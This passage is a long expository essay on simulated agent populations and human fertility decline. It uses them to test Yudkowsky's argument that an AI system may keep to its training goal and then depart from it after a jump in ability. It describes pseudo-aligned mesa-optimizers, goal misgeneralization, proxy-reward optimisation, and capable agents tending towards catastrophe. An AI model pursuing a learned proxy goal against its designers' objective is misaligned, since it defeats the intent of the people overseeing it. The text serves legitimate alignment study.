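# Self-made environmental change and cultural accumulation in simulated agent populations

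## The question and the ideas it rests on

A simulated agent population is a computer model in which many artificial agents act in a shared world and may learn, copy one another, reproduce and die. Biologists and computer scientists use such models to study processes that are too slow or too rare to watch. One such process is a species changing its own surroundings and then having to live in them. Humans are the extreme case. They live among foods, medicines and machines that their distant ancestors never encountered, and many people have fewer children than they could raise.

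Interest in simulating this comes largely from an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that human behavior closely served reproductive success for most of history, then diverged from it once people had technology their ancestors lacked, such as contraception. If so, humans caused the divergence through their own inventions. It remains an open question whether a population that received the same inventions from outside would have diverged in the same way.

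### The contraception argument

Yudkowsky had made the core of the argument by November 2007, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, which tries to explain why natural selection, which promotes only the spread of genes, produced brains that invented condoms. Yudkowsky argues that for millions of years no animal could have used the goal of spreading its genes, because no animal brain could work out that eating fat in autumn leads to offspring the following summer. Selection instead favored genes that made fatty food pleasant. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found pleasant. Those pleasures had tracked reproduction in the past, but the brain has no mechanism for checking whether they still do.

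*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to fear advanced AI, which MIRI published in 2022, adds a timetable. He counts about 50,000 years of fast human advance, with farming starting some 40,000 years in, and sees no immediate break between human behaviour and reproductive fitness at that point. He places the break later, when a great deal of new technology arrived very quickly by the standards of natural selection. People also began to reflect more on themselves, and culture came to shape them more strongly, so many of the conditions tying human behaviour to reproduction failed at about the same time. He forecasts from this that an AI system may keep to the goal of its training for a long while and then depart from it after a jump in ability.

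In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, use food to make the point. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), selection made humans enjoy the taste of sugar but gave them no direct desire for calories. Once humans had more control over their environment, they made sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, describes human desires as stand-ins for fitness that diverge from it as intelligence and technological options grow. Soares said on the *Clearer Thinking* podcast that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one once they could invent fast food.

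An obvious objection is that many people want children. In the supplement page *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply by imagining a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and ends illness. They expect most parents would come to accept it, which would mean that parents care about children and hardly at all about genes. They also claim that whenever a technology has offered people more of what they like, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction, humanity has taken it.

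Parts of this are disputed. Demographers have several explanations for falling fertility, and some critics deny that fitness is an objective in any useful sense. Others doubt that AI training resembles evolution closely enough for the forecast to follow. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, finds it implausible that AI research holds a hidden reserve like the one that culture released in humans. The narrower question of who made the change is hard to answer from human history, which happened only once. New technology, more self-reflection and a stronger pull from culture all arrived together, and there was no second human species for comparison that got the technology without inventing it.

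### Two loops and two goals

Two processes shape an animal's behavior at very different speeds. The outer loop is the slow process that selects or trains agents; for living things, it is natural selection over generations. The outer objective is whatever it selects for. In an evolving population, this is fitness in a stated environment, meaning the expected number of an agent's offspring that survive to reproduce. The inner loop is the learning an agent does within its lifetime, and the inner reward is the signal the agent learns to increase.

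Fifty thousand years ago sugar was scarce, and people who enjoyed it ate more of it and left more surviving children. The enjoyment spread over many generations (the outer loop) because it served fitness (the outer objective). A child born with it still had to learn which trees bore sweet fruit and in which month. That learning is the inner loop, and the pleasure of the taste is the inner reward. The child didn't need to know that fruit had anything to do with descendants. If the same child lived next to an ice cream shop, the inner loop would work just as well, and the child would soon learn the way there. Yudkowsky observes in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) that taste buds have not changed, while calories in rich countries have gone from scarce to harmful.

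AI researchers mostly know this distinction from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the outer process the base optimizer and its goal the base objective. If the base optimizer produces something that itself searches for good options, they call that product a mesa-optimizer and its goal the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is close to "inner reward" but not the same, because a mesa-optimizer has to search using an objective it represents internally, while a simple creature that learns by trial and error can have an inner reward without planning. Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example, but warn that it is only an evocative analogy.

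Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red and reaching a door earns reward. In these mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" are the same goal. If a researcher then paints the doors blue and adds some red objects, an agent that heads for the red objects still navigates as well as before, but it is pursuing the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned, meaning that its goal agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in some other environment.

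### Self-made and imposed change

Imposed (or exogenous) change is environmental change that does not depend on what the population does. Examples are the researcher repainting the doors in the maze and an ice age that humans lived through. Self-made (or endogenous) change is environmental change caused by the population's own actions. A practical test is whether the change would have been different if the population had behaved differently.

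Beavers offer an example of both self-made and imposed change. A beaver's dam floods the land around it, creating a self-made pond. The book's supplement also mentions studies in which beavers plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored visible leaks that people had made silent. These imposed leaks showed that what prompts a beaver to work differs from what keeps a dam intact. The Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010), an article on the psychologist Deirdre Barrett, draws a similar contrast for stimuli stronger than anything in nature. Animals meet these only in the laboratory and return to normal if they escape, but people live in an artificial world they made themselves, which is much harder to leave.

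Which label applies depends on whose actions one counts. Humans made contraception, so it is self-made for the human population, but a person born in 1990 could not have affected the invention of the pill. The same is true of a country that imports a medicine it did not help develop. Biologists call what passes between generations in this way ecological inheritance. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* explains that each generation partly constructs the selection pressures that act on later ones. A claim that some change was self-made therefore has to name a population and a period. For a simulation, the natural choice is the whole population over the whole run, since the outer loop acts on the population and inventions outlast their inventors.

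### Culture, artefacts and niches

Cultural accumulation is improvement over generations that happens because each generation learns from the last and adds to what it learned. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of science, in which new textbooks drop ideas that turned out wrong and the next generation of scientists starts from the improved version. He points out that humans have basically the same brains as they did 100,000 years ago, yet they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with no outside help.

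An artefact is anything an agent makes that stays in the environment and affects others, such as a dam, a candy bar or a written recipe. Artefacts matter here because they let one agent's choices change the options of agents it will never meet.

Niche construction occurs when organisms alter their environment and so change the selection that acts on them (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016, *An introduction to niche construction theory*). Biologists disagree over whether it should count as an evolutionary process on a par with natural selection. One advocate and several sceptics worked through that dispute together in *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014). We can study how self-made change affects behaviour without settling it. Niche construction can also happen with little or no culture, as it does with the beaver, but contraception required both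 niche construction and culture.

### Three hypotheses

The environment-only hypothesis holds that a new environment affects fitness in the same way whatever produced it. Sucralose, for example, would taste just as sweet and provide no calories if it occurred naturally instead of being invented by a chemist. The definition of pseudo-alignment fits this view because it concerns the environments in which two goals disagree, not how those environments arose. The hypothesis predicts that a fresh population moved into a world built by another population will lose as much fitness as the builders did, provided it has the same inherited rewards and learning ability.

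On the search hypothesis, self-made change differs from an ice age because agents' inner reward steers it. Agents keep and copy the inventions that yield reward, so the population keeps moving towards whatever yields the most, even where reward and fitness diverge. Yudkowsky described a commercial version in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007). A candy bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food humans evolved with, and competing makers keep improving the taste well after the product has begun to harm the buyer. Yudkowsky speculates that birth rates fall because the market supplies ever more tempting alternatives to children, while caring for children becomes no more attractive. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist makes the general claim that the more powerful an optimizer becomes, the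 less survives of anything its goal leaves out.

The search hypothesis has to assume that the world contains options that satisfy the reward but do nothing for fitness, and that agents can reach them. Suppose each food's sweetness equals its nutritional value plus an unrelated amount that varies just as widely, with both following a bell curve. If a population tries a hundred foods and keeps the sweetest, that food will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in nutrition. A population with imposed change, which gets a food at random, does worse because its food will on average be at the mean. If the hundred foods are joined by a sweetener that is sweeter than all of them but has no nutritional value, the searchers will choose it every time, while a population that gets a food at random will receive it about once in a hundred times.

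The pacing hypothesis is that self-made change is the milder kind, because the population's own learning sets its speed. A population can't make something until one of its members knows how, and the learning that produced an invention can also spread ways of coping with it. Laland and Brown (2006) make the closest argument in the literature, in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*. Adaptive lag is the mismatch between an organism's evolved traits and its present surroundings. Laland and Brown argue that this mismatch is not unusually large in modern humans, contrary to what many writers suppose. They think humans build a world largely to suit themselves and often use culture to buffer whatever mismatch remains.

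This conflicts with Yudkowsky's timetable less than it seems to. The inner loop runs at the speed of learning, and Yudkowsky's burst of technology was fast relative to the outer loop. For example, people learned to use the contraceptive pill within a few years of its arrival, while natural selection has since had two or three generations to respond. The real disagreement is over whether a world that suits people also promotes their fitness. *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that mistaken beliefs lead to failed predictions, which correct them, but that nothing comparable corrects a goal that has diverged from fitness. On that view, a population could learn to live comfortably in the world it had made and still keep losing fitness.

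### What a simulation would need

A simulation that could decide between these hypotheses needs five ingredients.

1. An outer loop. Some process has to select among agents over many generations, or there is no outer objective for their behaviour to depart from.
2. A separate inner reward. If the programmer pays agents directly in fitness, the two goals cannot come apart, however strange the world becomes.
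3. Cultural accumulation. Agents that start afresh each generation can invent only what one lifetime allows, and the human break, as Yudkowsky dates it, came after a very long build-up.
4. Artefacts that change the world. They have to persist and alter what other agents can do, and some of the possible ones must serve the inner reward without serving fitness. The agents have to find these for themselves. A contraceptive that the programmer puts into the world by hand is an imposed change.
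5. A control for who made the change. One comparison population should live through an exact copy of the changes that another population made, with no influence over them. If it loses just as much fitness, the maker is irrelevant to what a given environment does. The search hypothesis could survive that result, because it also concerns which environments come about in the first place, and testing that part takes a further population whose world changes by similar amounts in directions that no agent chose.

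## Human fertility decline and the models that explain it

Over the past 200 years, people of very different religions, languages and economies have come to limit their families to about two children or fewer, according to Colleran (2016) in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. Europe, the United States, Japan and a few other rich places went first, mostly in the 19th century. Others followed, some quickly. *Evoked and transmitted culture models* notes that women in Iran and Korea went from having about six children each to about two. In Western Europe, fertility has been below the level at which each generation replaces itself (about 2.1 children per woman) since the 1970s and 1980s. Desired family size has fallen too. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues, in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, cite surveys in which young women in Hong Kong gave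 an average ideal of 1.8 children in 1991 and 1.5 in 2011.

In *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, Alvergne and Stevens (2021) date the start of Europe's fertility transition to about two centuries before the contraceptive pill went on sale. They also note that fertility remains high in much of sub-Saharan Africa, including places where modern contraceptives are available. Colleran adds that withdrawal, which requires no invention, played a critical part in many declines. Yudkowsky's argument includes the pill as an invention that separated sex from reproduction. The pill may explain some of the later fall in fertility, but it cannot explain how the decline began.

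Richer people tended to have more children before the decline, but they cut their fertility first, and afterwards the link between wealth and family size usually vanished or turned negative. Someone who sought wealth and status in 1700 usually increased their own fitness without intending to, whereas seeking them today often competes with having children. Some researchers suspect that wealthier people still tend to have larger families within each social class, and that combining the classes hides this. Colleran nevertheless concludes that low fertility in rich countries does not maximise fitness. The human population kept growing during the decline, and whether that counts as success depends on how one measures fitness.

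### What caused the decline

Colleran sorts the evolutionary explanations by whether they address how low fertility began, how it spread or why it lasts. The adaptive-lag explanation addresses how it began. It holds that people have old desires for sex and status, not for a particular number of children, and that these desires led to low fertility in a new environment. Market economies changed what it takes to gain status, and contraceptives cut the link between sex and birth. This explanation is the closest to Yudkowsky's, but Colleran says little about it because hardly anyone has turned it into a formal theory of fertility decline.

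Human behavioural ecologists, who study behaviour as a set of trade-offs that affect fitness, explain the decline through the labour market instead. Where wages depend on skill, parents gain by spending more on each child's education, and there is no obvious point at which further spending stops being worthwhile. So they have fewer children and invest more in each. In a related explanation, children need inherited wealth to marry, so parents have fewer children to avoid dividing it among many heirs.

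Some of these researchers argue that small families still increase fitness in the long run, because a few well-placed children might leave more descendants than many poor ones. Colleran found no evidence of such a payoff. One team modelled the idea and had great difficulty finding conditions in which small, late families outlasted large, early ones. Without the payoff, the investment explanation also needs some adaptive lag, in which people keep seeking wealth even though it no longer leads to more descendants, as it once did.

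Cultural evolutionists attribute fertility decline to who learns from whom. People get their genes only from their parents, but they also get ideas from teachers, friends and celebrities, so a childless teacher may still influence hundreds of pupils. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd argue that people who delay marriage and children have an advantage in competing for high-status jobs. High-status people then have an outsized influence on everyone else, so the values that helped them get those jobs spread, and family size drops. Colleran objects that most models of this kind assume from the start that high-status people have fewer children, so they don't explain how the decline began.

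These explanations often predict the same behaviour, so the data do not separate them clearly. *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014) reports that in 22 Polish communities, a community's average education had a larger effect on its fertility decline than individual characteristics did. Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum (2026) review studies in which one person's fertility affects that of relatives, colleagues and friends. Both findings favour copying. But middle-income countries made the transition whatever their religious tradition, which suggests that people were responding to economic conditions. Alvergne and Stevens also take the slow early spread of modern contraception as a sign that people were not copying prestigious users at that stage. Economic change may well start a decline and copying then speed it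 up.

### How much copying it takes

A trait that reduces its carriers' fertility can spread if enough other people copy it, and a minimal model shows how much copying is needed. Suppose some people prefer small families and pass this preference on to their children. They have 1 − s children for every 1 that other people have, where s is the fraction by which the preference reduces fertility. When the children grow up, each one without the preference meets a random member of their own generation. If that person has the preference, the one without it adopts it with probability f, the copying rate.

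Take 1,000 people, of whom 10 are carriers, and let s be 0.2.

1. The 10 carriers leave 8 children, all carriers. The other 990 people leave 990.
2. About 8 non-carriers meet a carrier. If f is 0.1, then 0.8 of them convert on average, which makes 8.8 carriers. If f is 0.4, then 3.2 convert, which makes 11.2.

While the trait is rare, the number of carriers therefore changes by a factor of (1 − s)(1 + f) each generation, and the trait spreads if that factor is above 1. Here the factor is 0.88 at the lower copying rate and 1.12 at the higher one, and it equals 1 when f = 0.25. At the higher rate, the trait spreads even though everyone who adopts it has fewer children as a result.

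A trait growing by 12% a generation takes about 20 generations, or some 500 years, to become ten times as common. Real fertility fell much faster, so if copying drove the decline, people must have copied far more than the minimum. The threshold is slightly lower for a trait that nearly everyone already has, which persists as long as f is above 0.2. If the copying rate rose well past 0.25 for long enough to make the trait almost universal, then fell to 0.22, the trait would persist.

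### When schooling sets the copying rate

The copying rate f can vary with p, the share of people who value long schooling. If f = 0.1 × (1 + 3p), it rises from 0.1 to 0.4 as p rises from 0 to 1, and the small-family preference starts to spread once p passes one half. The preference still reduces births by the same amount, and people's inherited desires are unchanged, but parents who wanted educated children have changed the social surroundings in which it spreads. Biologists call this cultural niche construction, and it makes the fertility decline a consequence of self-made change.

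Ihara and Feldman (2004) built the first of a series of such models in *Cultural niche construction and the evolution of small family size*. In their model, children learn from their parents whether to value education. As that value becomes more common, children learn their family-size preferences less from their parents and more from other adults, such as teachers. Adults with few children are somewhat more likely to hold these influential positions, for example because they have more time to pursue them. Ihara and Feldman found that small families spread even when these adults are only slightly overrepresented in such positions, provided that education strongly shifts learning away from parents.

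Denton, Kendal and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*, let schooling raise the rate of copying among peers. They also added conformity, a tendency to adopt whatever the majority does. If parents pass on the trait without bias and nobody conforms, their condition for it to invade a fully schooled population has the same form as the one above:

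(1 − s/2)(1 + f₀(1 + γ)) > 1

Here f₀ is the copying rate without schooling, and γ measures how much schooling adds. The reduction in fertility is s/2 because a rare carrier almost always has a non-carrier partner, and such couples have half the full reduction. In one of their examples, s is 0.6 and f₀ is 0.2. If γ is 0.2, the factor is 0.87 and acceptance of contraception dies out. If γ is 2, the factor is 1.12 and everyone ends up accepting it.

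Conformity slows the trait's spread while it is rare and speeds it up once most people have it. Denton and colleagues also let education lower the death rate, as Ihara and Feldman had done. Births and deaths fell together if the trait could spread without the help of education, but if it needed education, deaths fell first and births followed after a delay. This difference is testable, and the historical record shows deaths falling first. The timescale fits less well, because their plotted runs cover 330 or 500 generations.

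One trait can also change how another affects fitness. In *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman (2012) studied a general model of this, not designed for fertility decline. One trait determines how much a second trait helps or harms fitness, and how strongly people prefer partners who match them on the second trait. Children learn mainly from their parents, and the model represents copying from others only as a fixed chance that a child differs from its parents.

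In one example with random mating, the second trait reduces fitness by 20% in people who have the first trait and by 60% in people who lack it. Mixed couples tend to pass on the second trait but not the first. Eventually everyone has both traits or nobody has either, depending on how common each was at the start. Two populations under identical rules can therefore end up very different, so an experiment that compares them has to start both with the same mix of traits.

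A trait that raises fitness may also make it easier for one that lowers fitness to spread later. *The life history of learning* (Fogarty, Creanza and Feldman, 2019) draws on observations of children in central Africa. Aka hunter-gatherer children learned mostly from their parents, especially before the age of 12, while children in neighbouring farming groups began learning from peers and other adults at a much younger age. The paper's model includes a trait, such as farming, that increases fertility but reduces the time parents spend with their children. Children then learn more from people outside the family, and a preference for small families would later depend on such learning to spread.

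None of this shows whether a change has different effects when a population makes it itself. In the model by Denton and colleagues, education affects the spread of contraception, but contraception has almost no effect on education. If an outside power imposed the same schooling at the same pace, acceptance of contraception would spread in almost the same way. In effect, the model is built on the environment-only hypothesis, which holds that it makes no difference who caused a change.

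### When death rates fall from outside

Wodarz and colleagues start from an imposed change, a fall in the death rate. Their simplest model has fast and slow reproducers, with birth rates r_f and r_s, sharing limited space and a common death rate d. Fast reproducers switch to slow reproduction by imitation at a net rate β. The slow reproducers take over if d is below

r_s / (1 + (r_f − r_s)/β)

and the fast ones win if d is above the same expression with r_f on top. Between the two thresholds, both types persist. With r_f = 0.08, r_s = 0.064 and β = 0.01, values that they use in one simulation, the thresholds are about 0.025 and 0.031.

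The death rate matters because space is limited. A crowded population with few deaths has little room for new offspring, so fast reproducers increase their share slowly while imitation continues. The effect disappears if the population can grow exponentially without limit. It also depends on slow reproducers having more influence than fast ones, an assumption that Wodarz and colleagues say needs more research.

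Lowering the death rate partway through a simulation made the population grow faster and, after a delay, reduced the average birth rate. The birth rate halved in about three generations, with parameters chosen to produce that speed. In another version, birth rates could change in small steps as people copied one another imperfectly. At low death rates, birth rates fell until the population died out.

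Wodarz and colleagues treat the fall in deaths as external because their model does not include sanitation and medicine, although humanity as a whole made those advances. The model predicts the same decline in fertility regardless of who made them.

### Whether low fertility can last

Most of these models leave out people who give the trait up. Alvergne and Stevens report that one in five people who have used modern contraception stop while they still want to avoid or delay pregnancy, most often because of side effects. If a fifth of carriers dropped the small-family preference in each generation, the growth factor at f = 0.4 would be 0.8 × (1 + 0.4 − 0.2) = 0.96, and the trait would become less common. This probably overstates the loss, because someone who stops taking a pill may still want a small family and use another method. Even so, a model has to count losses as well as gains. Contraceptive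 use is also a poor measure of whether someone wants few children. Colleran notes that in sub-Saharan Africa, where many women use contraception to space births, users often have more children than non-users.

It is also unclear why humans would copy non-parents so readily if doing so leaves them with fewer descendants. Sano and Takezawa (2025) let the tendency to learn from non-parents evolve genetically among 1,000 simulated agents. After 5,000 generations, agents learned from non-parents more than half the time in only one setting, where the world had just two possible traits and the better one changed in half of all generations. In a second set of simulations, the researchers kept the environment constant and fixed the rate of learning from non-parents. At the rates that had evolved, harmful traits never exceeded 20% of the population. When agents were twice as likely to copy a harmful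 trait as a useful one, it reached 89% in one setting. Learning from non-parents was therefore not enough to make a harmful trait common. The trait also had to be attractive, and an inherited reward that no longer tracks fitness could make it so.

Groups with high fertility may also grow. Old Order Anabaptists, such as the Amish, have large families in low-fertility America, and they adopt some modern technology while keeping the surrounding culture at a distance. A group that makes up 1% of a population, and whose members have twice as many surviving children as everyone else, would become the majority in seven generations if every child stayed. If half the children left in each generation and took up the majority's habits, the group's share of the population would stop growing.

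Creanza and colleagues examined an earlier model by Robert Rowthorn in which religious people have more children and marry only each other. In that model, a gene that inclines people to religion eventually spreads to everyone, even if many leave the faith. When Creanza and colleagues allowed some mixed marriages, carriers and non-carriers of the gene could coexist indefinitely. Small differences in fitness could change the outcome. In one example, the gene died out when belief raised fitness by 12% for all believers, but persisted when the gain was 11% for believers without the gene.

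Selection for larger families can work only if children resemble their parents in family size, which they do weakly. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes early British upper-class data in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that the link has weakened in France. After adjustment for social and economic factors, it was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born about 35 years earlier. Most earlier studies of developed countries had found the link stable or rising.

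Colleran describes two versions of a 2014 model by Kolk and colleagues of whether low fertility can last. In the first, children faithfully inherit their parents' preferences about family size. Low fertility spreads for a while, but people who prefer large families have more children, who share the preference, and they eventually dominate. In the second, children inherit preferences less faithfully, and people can have several preferences that affect fertility. Low fertility can then last, but only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing. If that is right, lasting low fertility in humans depends on continuing invention, because selection would gradually undo the effect of any single change.

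### Processed food

Processed food is another self-made change. A small-family preference usually has to pass from person to person, but a sweet, fatty snack appeals directly to inborn tastes, so someone who had never seen one and knew nobody who ate them would probably still like it. Copying and advertising help such foods spread, but they spread mainly through competition over taste. The harm to fitness is also less clear. Obesity can make it harder to conceive, but heart disease and most type 2 diabetes develop after people have had their children. Processed food is therefore a good example of an invention that satisfies an inherited reward while harming health, but a weaker example of one that reduces the number of descendants.

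### What a simulation would have to reproduce

A simulation of fertility decline should reproduce the order of events as well as the result. Deaths fall first and the population grows, then births fall substantially within one to three generations. Wealthier people start having fewer children first, and wealth changes from a predictor of large families to a predictor of small ones. Later populations make the transition at lower levels of development than the first ones did, perhaps because they are in contact with people who already have small families. Some closed groups continue to have large families. Fertility may drop below replacement and stay there for decades.

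The models above reproduce several of these facts with agents that have no desires. The modeller specifies the low-fertility trait, its disadvantage, and the rate at which others copy it. To test what happens to an inner reward, a simulation would need agents that inherit a desire for something like status, which once led to more offspring, and that can discover that smaller families now bring more of it. The agents would also have to build the schools, or whatever else speeds up copying. Smaller families should then affect schooling, as they plausibly did among humans when parents with fewer children could afford more education for each. With this feedback, a population that builds its own schools could end up with different fertility from one that receives them on a fixed schedule.

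## How to measure a departure from the outer objective

Judging whether a population has departed from its outer objective requires a standard to compare its births with. A simulation can record every birth, but people who argue about humans and evolution disagree over what the standard should be, and some doubt that natural selection provides one.

### Does natural selection have a target?

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths and lets all the pale ones breed, but only some of the darker ones. Each copy of the gene for paleness in the first generation leaves 45 copies in the next, and each copy of the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. These numbers are the genes' fitnesses. The breeder was selecting for pale moths, and the fitnesses measure only how strong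 that selection was.

The calculation is the same when birds do the selecting. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths became common because birds had more trouble seeing them, and pale moths returned when the air cleared. Sotala concludes that evolution selects for whatever traits are advantageous at the time, so there was never one fixed goal for humans to abandon. Humans still have the desires they were selected for, including a desire for children, and they have always weighed that desire against others. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception. Anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia.

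One commenter replied that the traits are "not drawn from a hat". The breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines which moths reproduce. In the wild, survival and reproduction determine which colour spreads. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because they survived and reproduced better there. Survival and reproduction also explain why pale moths came back, which "evolution selects for darkness" does not. They therefore summarise the process better than any list of colours.

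The reply seems right, and the rest of the dispute matters little here. In the same exchange, Sotala accepted a weaker form of the argument from evolution, in which inherited drives keep producing a behaviour after its effect on fitness has changed. To measure this, a researcher only has to work out how many surviving offspring the behaviour leads to in a stated environment, which doesn't require assuming that evolution aims at anything.

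### Three verdicts on humans

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that evolution has an objective and argues that humans have served it extremely well. Cannell measures this roughly by the number of copies of a species' genes, and humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. Cannell adds that if intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of earlier species that became intelligent and stopped breeding.

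TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous commenter, objected that selection favours a growing share of the gene pool, not growing total numbers. Suppose a gene makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but each copy of it makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. The gene will spread to the whole species even if the species then dies out.

How successful humans are depends on the measure. They are a great success by population size. Another commenter preferred total body mass, which puts humans second to cattle, a species that humans breed for food. Humans do only moderately well by births per woman, since the world average, which the same commenter gave as 2.3, is barely above replacement and many rich countries are well below it.

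Humans do worst when the number of children they have is compared with the number they could have had. The pseudonymous writer gwern, replying to Sotala, pointed to sperm donors who have hundreds of children and are unusual only in wanting so many. Most men could try the same but do not. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that sperm banks have to pay donors, and that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

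Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell replied that evolution runs many experiments at once and most fail. In many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, so childless people are not evidence of misalignment at the species level. TekhneMakre answered that misalignment has to be "judged against counterfactuals", meaning the fitness a person could have had by trying. By the end TekhneMakre had given up the idea that evolution has a utility function (a ranking of possible futures), but still held that selection for one thing had produced creatures that pursue another. Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection* also defends humans against the charge of misalignment, though a commenter suspected it of confusing the survival of a group with the fitness of its members.

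Cannell's measure is a reasonable way to judge whether intelligence has been good for human genes so far. It does not isolate what people pursue, because population size also depends on how capable they are. A population with better medicine can grow while its members put less and less effort into reproducing. To test whether reward diverges from fitness, it is better to compare the number of offspring animals have with the number they could have had. But every real animal falls short of that maximum, often through ignorance, so the shortfall has to be broken down by cause.

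### Goal shortfall and learning shortfall

Let W(b) be the fitness of an agent that follows behaviour b in environment E. The behaviour of everyone else counts as part of E. Three behaviours matter:

- b_fit, which gives the highest fitness possible in E
- b_rew, which gives the highest inner reward possible in E
- b_act, which is what the agent actually does

The fitness lost then splits into two parts:

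goal shortfall = W(b_fit) − W(b_rew)

learning shortfall = W(b_rew) − W(b_act)

The goal shortfall and the learning shortfall add up to the total shortfall, W(b_fit) − W(b_act). The learning shortfall can be negative, but the goal shortfall cannot, because nothing has higher fitness than b_fit.

Suppose an agent lives for ten steps. Each step spent mating gives a reward of 2 and, on average, 0.4 surviving offspring. At first nothing else is worth doing, so mating at every step is best for both reward and fitness. This yields 4 surviving offspring on average, and the goal shortfall is zero. Then an agent in the population invents an artefact that gives a reward of 3 per step and no offspring.

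| Behaviour after the invention | Steps mating | Steps using the artefact | Reward | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for fitness | 10 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Best for reward | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| What the agent does | 4 | 6 | 26 | 1.6 |

The goal shortfall is now 4, but the agent has lost only 2.4 offspring, so its learning shortfall is 0 − 1.6 = −1.6. It still has 1.6 offspring because it has not yet learned to use the artefact all the time. An agent that chose between mating and the artefact by tossing a coin would have 2 offspring.

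A birth count doesn't separate a goal shortfall from a learning shortfall. Before the invention, an agent that mated four times and wasted the other six steps would also have had 1.6 offspring, but its whole loss would have been a learning shortfall. Births can also fall while the environment stays the same. If the agent with the artefact improves and uses it nine times out of ten, its offspring drop from 1.6 to 0.4, although the goal shortfall is still 4. In populations that accumulate culture, copying makes agents better at getting reward, so an invention could create a goal shortfall immediately but reduce births only generations later, once everyone has learned to use it.

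Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents in many small simulated worlds a proxy reward that only partly matched the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agents optimised the proxy harder. Stopping early avoids the fall, and the researchers derived a rule for when to stop. Their worlds contained nothing that the agents had invented, so the 19.3% figure cannot be used to estimate how often artefacts would cause such a fall.

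*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more extreme result for agents that a designer rewards only for outcomes. Under the paper's assumptions, simple or random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good outcomes.

An imperfect reward does not always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are wrong, but it ranks every option correctly, so optimising it harder cannot systematically make things worse. Errors do harm when they favour particular options. A theorem in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) relates the loss from optimising a proxy to the proxy's errors, and one large overestimate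 can cause a big loss. The inner reward overestimates the artefact in this way, ranking it above mating even though it is worth nothing to fitness.

### Ties, jumps and starting values

The formal measure closest to the goal shortfall is regret, as defined in Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues' *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They study a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the corner, so "go to the corner" works as a stand-in for "go to the cheese". Regret is the return an agent loses compared with the best policy for that maze under the true goal. Their definitions identify mazes in which some policy that is perfect for the stand-in goal has more than a chosen amount of regret. If fitness replaces the true goal, the goal shortfall is the regret of the reward-maximising behaviour.

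The word "some" is needed because several policies may be equally good for the stand-in goal but differ in how well they serve the true one. If the artefact gave a reward of exactly 2, every mixture of mating and artefact use would maximise reward, and the goal shortfall could be anything from 0 to 4. In such cases, a researcher should report the range of possible shortfalls.

The goal shortfall in the example also jumps: an agent that maximises reward loses no offspring when the artefact's reward is 1.9, but loses all 4 when it is 2.1. The change is more gradual if agents tire of the artefact. Suppose the first use gives a reward of 3 and each later use gives 0.4 less than the one before. The best plan for reward is then to use the artefact three times and mate seven times, which leaves 2.8 offspring and a goal shortfall of 1.2. A simulation in which rewards never fade will therefore tend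 to produce sudden jumps in the shortfall, regardless of who makes the artefacts.

The goal shortfall also doesn't have to start at zero. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) placed agents in a small grid with two boxes. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it one step after opening the box. An agent's fitness was the number of meals it ate.

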